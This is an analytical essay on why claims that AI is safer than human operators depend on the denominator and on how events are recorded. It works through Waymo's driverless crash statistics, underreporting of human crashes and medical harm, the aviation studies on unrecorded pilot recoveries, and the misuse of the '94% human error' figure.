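# The missing denominator in claims that AI is safer than human operators

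## What a comparison between human and AI safety has to count

Safety comparisons between AI systems and people compare how often harm occurs when the AI does the work with how often it occurs when people do it. Companies and regulators use these comparisons when they argue over whether an AI system should drive a car, help diagnose a patient or remove posts from a social network. The best-known ones are about driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

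To get that figure, the company needed what it calls "4 simple counts": the crashes and miles of its own cars and of human drivers. Its own crashes come from the reports it files under the Standing General Order (SGO), a US federal order that has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. For its own miles, it counts only those its cars drove with no human in the vehicle responsible for taking over. The human crashes come from police records, and the human miles from state traffic estimates for the same areas. Because many people never report a crash to the police, Waymo also raised the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes.

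The crash data for autonomous vehicles came from a fleet covered in sensors and legally required to report crashes, while the data for human drivers depends on whether somebody called the police. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* mentions that drivers in a fender-bender may not call because they want to keep their insurance rates down.

### Rates, ratios and the chance of being recorded

A safety rate is the number of harmful events or errors (the numerator) divided by the number of opportunities for them (the denominator, or exposure), such as miles driven, patients seen or posts reviewed. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains why a numerator means so little on its own. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems.

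A rate ratio is the AI's event rate divided by the human benchmark, the human event rate chosen for the comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. They counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. The ratio is 0.32, which means Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

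Headlines often invert the ratio. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is a ratio of 0.18, which makes them between five and six times rarer. Axios quotes the company as calling its cars "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Waymo's figures reach that multiple only when the numerator is limited to a narrower set of crashes, such as those that cause serious injury.

All of this takes for granted that the events in the data are the events that happened. The chance that an event which happened appears in the data is its recording probability. When that chance differs between human and AI events, or between failures and successes, the comparison suffers from asymmetric observability. The effect on a rate ratio is simple to derive. Suppose a million miles of driving contain ten crashes and each has a 50% chance of entering the data. The data will then contain five on average: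 the true rate times the recording probability. Doing this for both sides and dividing gives

> observed ratio = (AI recording probability × true AI rate) / (human recording probability × true human rate)

The observed ratio is therefore the true ratio multiplied by a bias factor, which is the probability that an AI event is recorded divided by the probability that a human event is recorded. If the same share of events goes unrecorded on both sides, the factor is one and the observed ratio equals the true ratio, however large that share is.

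Suppose AI and human drivers both crash ten times per million miles, but the company reports every AI crash and the police hear of only half the human ones. The data would show ten AI crashes and five human ones, so the AI would look twice as dangerous as people when it is equally safe. Real reporting rates for human crashes are in this range. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), written for the US road safety regulator, estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If every AI crash were recorded, this underreporting would inflate the AI's crash rate relative to the human rate by a factor of 2.5 for property damage and about 1.5 for injuries. The unreported injury crashes are mostly minor or moderate, so the bias should shrink as the crashes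 being compared become more serious.

The second invented case has the opposite effect on the comparison. An AI makes ten errors per million miles, each of which would cause a crash, but it drives in supervised operation, meaning that a human watches and can correct it. The human corrects nine of the ten errors, leaving no record of them. One crash enters the data, against ten for human drivers, whose crashes are all recorded, so the AI looks ten times safer than it is alone. Nobody has falsified the data, and it would be correct to claim that the AI and its supervisor together crash once per million miles. The AI's recording probability is 0.1 only if the claim is about the AI without the supervisor, so the number to use in the formula depends on the claim.

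If both distortions are present, the factor is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, so the AI looks five times safer than it is. Biases in opposite directions cancel only if they happen to be the same size.

The formula also needs the same definition of the event for humans and AI, and this can matter more than anything else in it. Throughout the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, the SGO covered almost any physical contact. They therefore read the crash narratives and kept only the police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police, whether or not anyone did. This removed 78% of the reported crashes across all companies and left 64 of 372 for Waymo's driverless cars. Had they kept all 372, with the same miles and police data, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, or 1.8 times the human rate.

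The result therefore depends heavily on a subjective judgement about which crashes were police-reportable. But for Waymo's rate to equal the human one, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to count, so Teoh and colleagues would have to be wrong about roughly 140 of the 308 they rejected. They also counted every "maybe" as police-reportable, which raises Waymo's rate.

Crash records can also contain duplicates, because several companies may have to report the same crash and each may file updates. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, so counting the raw records would have overstated the AI numerator by 73%.

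### The four cells of a complete record

Each opportunity for harm ends in a failure or a success, so a complete record would count human failures, human successes, AI failures and AI successes. For each type of operator, failures and successes add up to the exposure, so a good mileage figure already accounts for the successes in aggregate. But it doesn't distinguish an uneventful mile from one in which the driver braked just in time for a child. Braking in time is a recovery, an action that stops a fault or hazard from becoming a harmful event, and recoveries usually go unrecorded.

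| | Driving | Medicine | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human failure | Partly filled, from police reports | About half filled in US hospitals | Filled where someone rechecks the decision |
| Human success | Miles, without recoveries | Patient numbers, with few recoveries | Decision counts, mostly unchecked |
| AI failure | Nearly full for US driverless cars | Hard to separate from human failures | Filled where someone rechecks the decision |
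| AI success | Miles, where the operator publishes them | Hard to separate from human successes | Decision counts, mostly unchecked |

The medical figure comes from *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems missed half of the harm events that the inspectors had identified among Medicare patients. Staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury and hospitalisation, even though such falls are hard to overlook. An AI system whose every error was logged would be at a heavy disadvantage in a comparison with human error counts drawn from these reports.

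AI errors in medicine are not reliably logged. Santoro points out that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions an AI informed, so a hospital that knows a patient was harmed may not know whether an AI was involved. Regulators also have not settled whether the denominator should be AI outputs, AI-assisted decisions or patient encounters.

Content moderation poses a different problem. Platforms can log every removal, whether by software or a moderator, so there can be plenty of data on both humans and AI. But a log entry records only the decision, and someone has to check it again, after an appeal or in an audit, to learn whether it was right. A harmful post that stays up may leave no record unless a user complains.

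Aviation has unusually rich safety data, which give some idea of how many successful human interventions an accident count can miss. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), cites an estimate that crews must deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. It puts the chance of a fatal accident on a commercial jet passenger flight at about two in ten million. That is roughly a million flights with a crew intervention for every fatal accident. Many of those malfunctions would have been harmless anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevented. Still, investigators examine the accident in detail, while airlines and regulators rarely collect or analyse data on the interventions.

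### Four faults that people run together

Complaints about a "missing denominator" can refer to any of four faults. Each needs a different fix, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The literal missing denominator is exposure, which for cars means miles driven. The SGO requires companies to report crashes but not miles. The neurosurgeon Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, calls the result "a numerator with no denominator". Santoro treats driving as the one field of AI where this problem largely does not exist, which seems too generous. Teoh and colleagues had to restrict their comparison to Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage. They found 41 police-reportable crashes for driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed, and 64 for Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell from those counts which company's cars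 were safer. Crash counts without mileage can make a fleet look either safer or more dangerous than it is, although a growing fleet will tend to look as if it is becoming more dangerous. Companies could fix this by publishing their mileage.

That remedy does not correct for unequal recording of failures. A regulator could know every mile driven and still be comparing all of one side's crashes, however minor, with only the more serious half of the other's. In driving, this bias mostly makes the AI look worse, for the reasons given in the first invented case. In medicine, it could easily make the AI look better if hospitals record its mistakes under the name of the doctor who signed off on them. Analysts can apply the same threshold to both records, as Teoh and colleagues did, or estimate the missing share and add it back, as Waymo did for injury crashes.

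The bias from unrecorded recoveries is easy to overstate. When a driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, no database records the braking, but the human crash rate is lower because of it. If the comparison is between human drivers and cars in driverless operation, each side's crash rate already reflects its own recoveries. Leaving out recoveries makes the AI look safer than it is in two other situations. The first is when a human supervises the AI, because the human's recoveries lower the AI's failure count, as in the second invented case. The second is when planners argue from causes instead of rates. They reason that human error contributes to most accidents, so removing the human will remove most accidents, but they ignore the accidents that humans prevent. More complete crash reporting would not correct either mistake.

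Even if every incident is recorded on both sides, the humans and the AI can have worked under different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human crashes, even after the study excluded motorways from both. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. The choice of human drivers also matters. The average driver's record includes drunk and distracted driving, so it measures how people do drive and is a poor guide to how well a sober, attentive person could. These differences change the true rates rather than the probability that an incident is recorded, and the direction of the change depends on whose conditions were easier.

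*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on deployed AI in general by the computer scientists Lin, Guo and colleagues, gives a similar list. Its exposure mismatch is the missing denominator in the literal sense, its domain mismatch corresponds to unlike conditions, and its capture mismatch covers differences in which events enter the data and how. The paper adds a construct mismatch, where the measured event does not represent the capability in the claim. For example, crashes in supervised operation measure the AI and its human supervisor together, but the claim is often about the AI alone.

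### Three positions

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what the existing comparisons show. Slotkin holds that driverless cars are already safer than human drivers in the areas where they operate, and that the public tolerates deaths caused by people while demanding flawless machines. On this view, the AI's lead is larger than the raw records suggest because some human crashes go unreported. Slotkin also wants every operator to report its miles, so the position does not require believing that the data are good enough.

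Holbrook and colleagues raise a different concern, that plans for automation rest on records of what people do wrong. They argue that any prediction of how safe an autonomous replacement will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect" until someone understands how human operators keep things from going wrong. Their evidence concerns pilots and air traffic controllers, and how far it applies to someone commuting by car is debatable.

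Lin and colleagues see an earlier problem in treating data that regulators and companies gathered for monitoring as if it were designed for comparison. Incident reports can reveal a defect, but without matched outcomes, exposure and conditions, they cannot show whether an AI is safer than people. Lin and colleagues accept that studies that adjust for exposure, including Waymo's, give stronger evidence within the places and conditions they covered.

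## The case that AI is already safer and human error is undercounted

Slotkin believes the evidence for driverless cars is already good enough to act on, and that the main obstacle is how people judge machines. Slotkin argues that the double standard between people and machines "allows people to die" because it slows the adoption of safer technology.

The main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote team to confirm before they proceed. The requests came in faster than the team could answer them. Videos of Waymos stuck at intersections spread on social media, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. No Waymo crashed, and the company later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night. Slotkin notes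 that about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers on an average day, and that those deaths did not make the news.

Slotkin has two psychological explanations for this. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, which behavioural scientists call algorithm aversion. These would explain why someone might reject good evidence, but they don't show whether the evidence is good, including whether Waymo's human benchmark is sound.

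Slotkin first made the case in a *New York Times* essay in December 2025. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo". Slotkin denies that he was paid for this advocacy or has a financial interest in any driverless car company, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since organised Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, with 18 other clinicians as founding signatories. They write that the safety data have "reached a threshold we cannot responsibly ignore". They also want every operator to publish crash rates per mile, and independent auditors to check those rates against police, insurance and medical records.

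### Waymo's figures

Nearly all the evidence in these arguments comes from one company, Waymo. Its latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June. In the table, "serious-injury" crashes include fatal ones, and "airbag" crashes are those in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
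|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 1.32 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 1.93 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 1.23 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 2.77 |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 1.61 |

Waymo summarises this as 95% fewer serious-injury crashes (55 fewer) and 82% fewer airbag crashes (357 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Those figures work out to about 58 serious-injury crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, and about 437 airbag crashes for human drivers and about 80 for Waymo.

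Slotkin describes three such crashes, which killed two people and seriously injured one, and says the Waymo was not at fault in any of them. In one, a driver doing about 98 mph in central San Francisco set off a seven-car pile-up that included an empty Waymo. But three crashes are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The open letter describes the results as "strengthening", from an 85% reduction at 56.7 million miles to 92% at 170 million, but with counts this low, much of that rise could be chance. The airbag figure is based on far more events and deserves more weight.

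Waymo's reported reduction in crashes with any injury has barely changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on crash types, cites an 80% reduction over the company's first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo now reports 82%. The reduction is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

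Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the US rate for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, compared with the two that Slotkin counts. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis, and the difference between three deaths and two is too small to show much. Waymo also has indirect evidence from reconstructing fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and putting its software in the simulated cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation. Claims about lives saved therefore rest on inferring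 the effect on deaths from data on injuries and airbag deployments.

### Why the real gap could be larger

Advocates add that an uncorrected comparison makes the AI look worse than it is, because companies must report almost every contact their driverless cars make, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. If the AI still has the lower crash rate, the true gap is at least as large as the observed one.

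A favourable result is then "conservative", meaning that the known error can only have made it less favourable. This argument is useful because it depends only on the direction of the bias, not its size. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* applies it to the September figures and concludes that robotaxis are "likely even safer than the figures suggest", citing the shares of property-damage and injury crashes that people never report.

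But this counts unreported crashes twice in the injury figure, because Waymo has already adjusted the human rate for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The unreported property-damage crashes are also irrelevant, since none of the headline figures measures property damage.

Waymo did not adjust the airbag and serious-injury figures for underreporting. Nobody has estimated how many human airbag crashes go unreported. If it were 20%, the reduction would rise from 82% to 85%. The change for serious injuries would be even smaller, because few people fail to report a crash that puts someone in hospital. Waymo also counts one of its own crashes as serious only if the police report says so, so both the Waymo and human counts depend on police reports. Underreporting does make these estimates conservative, but this strengthens the conclusion that Waymo is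 safer more than it increases the estimated reduction.

It also relies on companies reporting honestly, and Slotkin's essay describes a case in which one did not. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to federal regulators but left out the dragging, and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Omissions like this could change a count of serious crashes, even though this one would not have changed a count of all crashes.

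### What else has to be true

A result that favours the AI is conservative only if its operator reports fully and both sides count the same outcome. Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state now carry no passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Waymo answers that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but a weaker one for the 95% drop in serious injuries, part of which could still be due to empty seats.

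Reports on an AI's safety record should also disclose human help. Waymo's remote agents can advise a car but do not drive it. Slotkin was once in a Waymo that stopped behind a construction dumpster and set off again just before an agent's voice came on, and still doesn't know whether the agent helped. Any crashes the agents prevent, like those a human supervisor prevents, bias the comparison in the AI's favour only if the claim is about the software alone.

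The driving conditions have to match as well. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, which could favour either side. Underreporting favours humans, but analysts can't call the overall result conservative without knowing that the other errors are smaller or also favour humans.

### Compared with what, in medicine

Defant sums up the case for driverless cars as "the human driver is the control group". By the same reasoning, the control group in medicine is ordinary care, which harms many patients. The federal review of Medicare patients suggests that hospitals fail to record about half of that harm. Someone who hears about an AI's missed diagnosis should therefore ask how often doctors miss the same diagnosis, and should not expect hospital records to give the full answer.

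Suppose doctors miss ten of every hundred cancers, but their hospital finds out about only five of those misses. An AI misses eight of every hundred, and the hospital finds out about all eight because it is testing the AI and has a panel recheck every scan. The hospital's records would show eight misses for the AI and five for the doctors, even though the AI caught two more cancers.

Slotkin also expects feelings to distort the comparison, because patients will experience a bad outcome from an AI differently from the same outcome under a doctor they trust, "even when the AI is measurably more accurate". Slotkin writes that most Americans would feel uneasy about a doctor who used AI for diagnosis, yet more than 90% of patients who have had AI-assisted screening report being satisfied. This suggests that familiarity reduces the discomfort. Satisfaction doesn't measure the AI's accuracy, though,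 since a satisfied patient may have a tumour that nobody has found.

The argument from conservative bias does not carry over from driving to medicine. It depends on a rule that makes companies report nearly everything their machines do wrong, whereas in hospitals an AI's errors can be recorded as the doctor's. Medical AI should still be compared with the alternative, but the gaps in human records do not show which is safer. Where a doctor uses the AI as an aid, the comparison should be between doctors with it and doctors without it.

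### Whether safer than people is safe enough

These arguments support a policy only if we accept the moral premise that a statistical improvement is enough to justify deployment, even though the machine will still kill some people. In the *New York Times* essay, which Schneier quotes, Slotkin supports this premise with a comparison to medical trials, which researchers sometimes stop early because the treatment is working so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo.

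If AI already drives more safely than people, delaying its deployment leads to avoidable harm. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Slotkin compared US road deaths to losing a planeload of people every day. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which deploying cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

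Driverless cars prevent few serious crashes at today's scale. Waymo (2026) said in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At its current crash rates, a fleet that size prevents about 42 serious-injury crashes a year. It drives less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans travel by road each year. Slotkin's hope of saving tens of thousands of lives a year assumes a future in which driverless cars do most of the driving.

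Delay now could still lead to many more deaths if it pushes back all later adoption. Suppose driverless cars would eventually prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and a ban makes every stage of their adoption happen one year later. The total loss is then 20,000 lives, however slow the rollout, because each year gets the benefit the previous year would have had. But a ban in one city may not delay adoption elsewhere, since the company can send the same cars to another city. The safety gains would also have to hold on roads with little evidence so far. Waymo's figures exclude motorways, and in June 2026 it suspended motorway driving after several of its cars entered sections closed for construction. Deploying too early can also cause delay. After the Cruise crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later closed it down.

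The main objection to the moral premise also uses medical trials as an analogy. Schneier quotes a co-writer of the autonomous-vehicle book *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who argues that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse deaths in its trial by saying people would have died of cancer anyway. Several of Schneier's readers replied that trials do work roughly like this. Patients die in both arms of a cancer trial, and deaths count against the drug only if there are more among those who take it than among those who don't.

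The readers are right about the statistics, but part of the objection still holds. Patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, while a pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a Waymo. Trials also have independent monitors and usually assign patients at random. Waymo's miles were not randomly assigned, and its own employees wrote the 2025 study that the open letter cites. These differences weaken Slotkin's use of the analogy as much as the objectors'. Waymo itself judges whether its cars are safe enough before it releases new software. It does this in what it calls a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and does not treat a lower crash rate as proof.

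Others accept the comparison with human drivers but think it sets too low a bar. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A city deciding what to fund could therefore reasonably compare robotaxis with buses. The article adds that crash counts leave out incidents in which Waymos block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. The open letter's signatories want investment in public transport to continue alongside driverless cars. Their position is a fair reply when the question is whether to allow robotaxis, which private companies pay for, but not when robotaxis and public transport compete for street space.

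## The case that human successes are left out

Slotkin argues that safety records leave out many human failures. Some aviation researchers complain instead that the records leave out nearly everything people do right. The best-known version of this complaint comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasts two definitions of safety. Under what Hollnagel calls Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so managers look for the causes of accidents and try to remove them. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, so managers also need to understand how people make that happen.

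According to Holbrook and colleagues, Hollnagel thinks things go right partly because people keep adjusting their work to the situation, which no written procedure can fully anticipate. They cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% stayed fully within the height and track limits of the published arrival routes. Nobody knows how many of the other flights had a good reason to deviate, such as avoiding a storm. But an automated system that always followed the published route would fly differently from about seven in eight of today's flights.

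The two definitions are compatible. Holbrook and colleagues want airlines to keep investigating accidents, but they disagree with people who look only at accidents and conclude that human operators are mainly a source of risk.

### How the NASA team looked for successes

When Holbrook and colleagues wrote their 2019 study, NASA was planning to automate more of flying, and Uber was promoting air taxis. Uber had argued that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, so the safest course was to reach full autonomy "as quickly as possible". Holbrook and colleagues objected that Uber had not considered what pilots do on ordinary flights. Their criticism was of predictions like Uber's, which affects how widely it applies.

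The team interviewed 21 airline pilots at a US airport between flights and asked each to describe something unexpected that had happened in routine flying. They also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers with an average of 33 years' experience. The answers included many small precautions. Pilots prepared a second plan before they needed one, listened to other crews on the shared radio frequency, and put off a decision when acting early could make things worse. Ten of the 12 controllers said they did something like this at least once in every session at their position, and controllers work several sessions per shift. The sample was small, and the controllers had just sat through a presentation on resilience, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

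All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had used one to describe what they did well. They explained that adapting to routine problems was "what they get paid to do", and that they might report a success only if it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud. The forms don't encourage reporting successes either. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has 17 codes for the primary problem but only four for what the controller did about it.

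Holbrook and colleagues extended this finding to operators in general, although the evidence came from controllers. Holbrook (2021), in the *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*, suggests that operators are less likely to report anything they regard as "just part of the job". This could plausibly explain why pilots don't report their recoveries, but it is an inference.

The team then looked for recoveries in flight-recorder data. They took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet on approach and 500 that were not, and trained a neural network to recognise the conditions that tend to come before the excess speed. Among the flights that ended normally, they searched for moments when the estimated risk rose and then fell again. In one of the two examples they describe, the pilot selected a lower speed, and in the other the pilot slowed the descent.

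Researchers mapped where pilots tested their rudder and other control surfaces before 980 departures from Barcelona. Pilots may choose when to do this, but nearly half did it at the same turn on the way to the runway. The researchers attribute this to pilots waiting until they can see the queue and have less to do.

These analyses show that recoveries can leave traces in data that airlines already hold but often examine only when a flight breaks a preset limit. They don't show how many accidents the pilots prevented. Excess speed at 1,000 feet is one sign of an unstable approach. According to a 2013 report by a joint working group of industry and the US aviation regulator (the FAA), 87% of unstable approaches end in a landing within all limits. Another 10% end in a safe landing that exceeds some limit, for instance by touching down slightly too far along the runway. In the remaining 3%, the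 crew abandons the approach and goes around. Some of the landings were probably safe only because the pilots corrected the approach later, so these figures don't show what would have happened without the pilots.

### Where the figure of 157,000 comes from

Holbrook's 2021 paper quantifies the imbalance between human successes and failures. It starts with the 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and the 388 accidents among them in which someone died or the aircraft was lost. Holbrook then applies findings from other research that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents and that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Barshi's 2025 NASA webinar, *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, gives the number in every cell.

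| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human action identified as a factor | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| No human action identified | 78 | 195,199,690 |
| Total | 388 | 243,999,612 |

Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400. Holbrook concludes that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident their error contributes to.

This figure is useful to pilots' unions. NASA researchers repeat it in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of ALPA, the North American pilots' union. The article also includes the union's case against flying with smaller crews. But the figure can't show how many pilots an airliner needs, because nobody recorded how many of the interventions took two people.

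Neither percentage was measured on the flights in the table. The 80% is the top of a 70% to 80% range from a 2003 book. Using 70% would give about 272 error-related accidents and a ratio of about 180,000, so this uncertainty hardly matters.

The 20% matters more because it is a count of flights on which something broke and the crew had to deal with it. It comes from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers watch a sample of an airline's normal flights and record the threats and errors that arise and how the crew handles them. The FAA working group combined results from 9,155 such flights and reported that malfunctions "were noted to be a threat" on 20% of normal flights.

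These audits are still among the best sources on what happens when nothing goes badly wrong, because an observer doesn't have to wait for an accident or rely on pilots to report themselves. But the observers are trained to look for threats and errors, so they can miss a precaution that stops a threat from arising. They usually record praise for a crew in written comments, which are hard to count.

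### From interventions to averted accidents

Not every intervention averts an accident. The ratio of accidents prevented to accidents caused would be 157,000 only if every one of those 48.8 million flights would have crashed without the crew's help, which nobody believes. The table below shows the ratio under other assumptions. The last column is for a hypothetical machine that makes none of the errors behind the 310 accidents and no new ones of its own. It gives the share of the dangerous malfunctions the machine could fail to handle before it became less safe than the pilots.

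| Interventions that averted an accident | Accidents averted | Averted per error-related accident | Share the machine could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 1 | 100% |

If the share is one in 10,000, pilots still prevent 16 accidents for each one their errors contribute to. A machine that made no errors of its own would then make flying less safe if it failed to handle more than about 6% of the dangerous malfunctions. At one in 157,000, the two numbers are equal, and below that, pilots' errors contribute to more accidents than pilots prevent by handling malfunctions.

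Nobody has measured this share. The FAA working group found that investigators named a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents it reviewed, no higher than the 20% of normal flights that have one. That could be because most malfunctions are harmless or because crews are very good at handling the dangerous ones. The group also picked accidents that involved the systems controlling an aircraft's flight path, so its sample doesn't represent accidents in general.

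Barshi calls the figure of 157,000 conservative because pilots intervene in some way on every flight. The audits support a higher count. Crews faced bad weather on almost 60% of flights and completed only one flight in ten as originally planned. But steering around a cloud is less likely to prevent an accident than handling an engine failure. Counting routine adjustments therefore raises the number of interventions but lowers the average chance that an intervention prevented an accident.

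Barshi prefers a bolder ratio, attributing every safe flight to human capabilities and every accident to human limitations. This gives 628,865 successes per failure. But that number is the accident rate inverted. A pilotless fleet with the same accident rate would have the same ratio, so the ratio can't measure what pilots contribute.

The table also puts some of the best human recoveries in the wrong column. In January 2009, a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of birds. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. US investigators concluded that ditching gave the people on board the best chance of survival, but the flight meets Holbrook's definition of an accident because the aircraft was lost.

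### What the 94% claim measured

In driving, the best-known argument from human failures is that human error causes 94% of crashes. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traces the similar claim that people cause some 90% of crashes to sources that include a 1979 study. Smith considered this claim a good starting point for discussing automated driving but a bad conclusion, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

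The 94% comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page statistical summary by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. NHTSA had sent investigators to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest.

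NHTSA wrote in the summary that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". This matters partly because the driver is usually the last to act. If someone takes an icy, badly designed bend too fast, the critical reason may be the driver's speed, and the total then leaves out the ice and the bend. The investigators also did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly noticed faults visible from outside. Someone who wanted Maine to end vehicle safety inspections nevertheless told its legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%.

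The sample was also limited to crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed towing, according to Mueller (2022) in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*.

Despite its own warning, NHTSA said on its web page on automated vehicles that 94% of serious crashes "are due to human error", and a senior NHTSA official told Congress much the same in 2017, according to Streetsblog. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called the continued use of the figure "dangerous". She argued that it relieves everyone except the driver of responsibility, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she added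 that self-driving advocates had used it to claim that their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure within days of her first remarks.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, argues in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* that replacing human drivers would not necessarily prevent the 94% of crashes attributed to them. He says that figure includes drivers who failed to avoid a crash that something else had started. An automated car will face the same outside hazards, may handle them no better, and will also make mistakes of its own. Koopman therefore rejects the inference that only 6% of crashes would remain, which would make the machines almost 20 times safer.

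Even a perfect count of human-caused crashes would not show that machines are safer. Suppose people crash 100 times over some distance, and 94 of those crashes are entirely their fault. Replacing the drivers with machines removes those 94 crashes but adds any that the machines cause and any that people would have avoided but the machines do not. That could add five crashes or 500, and the number can't be worked out from the 94% figure. The percentage would also stay the same if human drivers became twice as safe and every type of crash fell by half.

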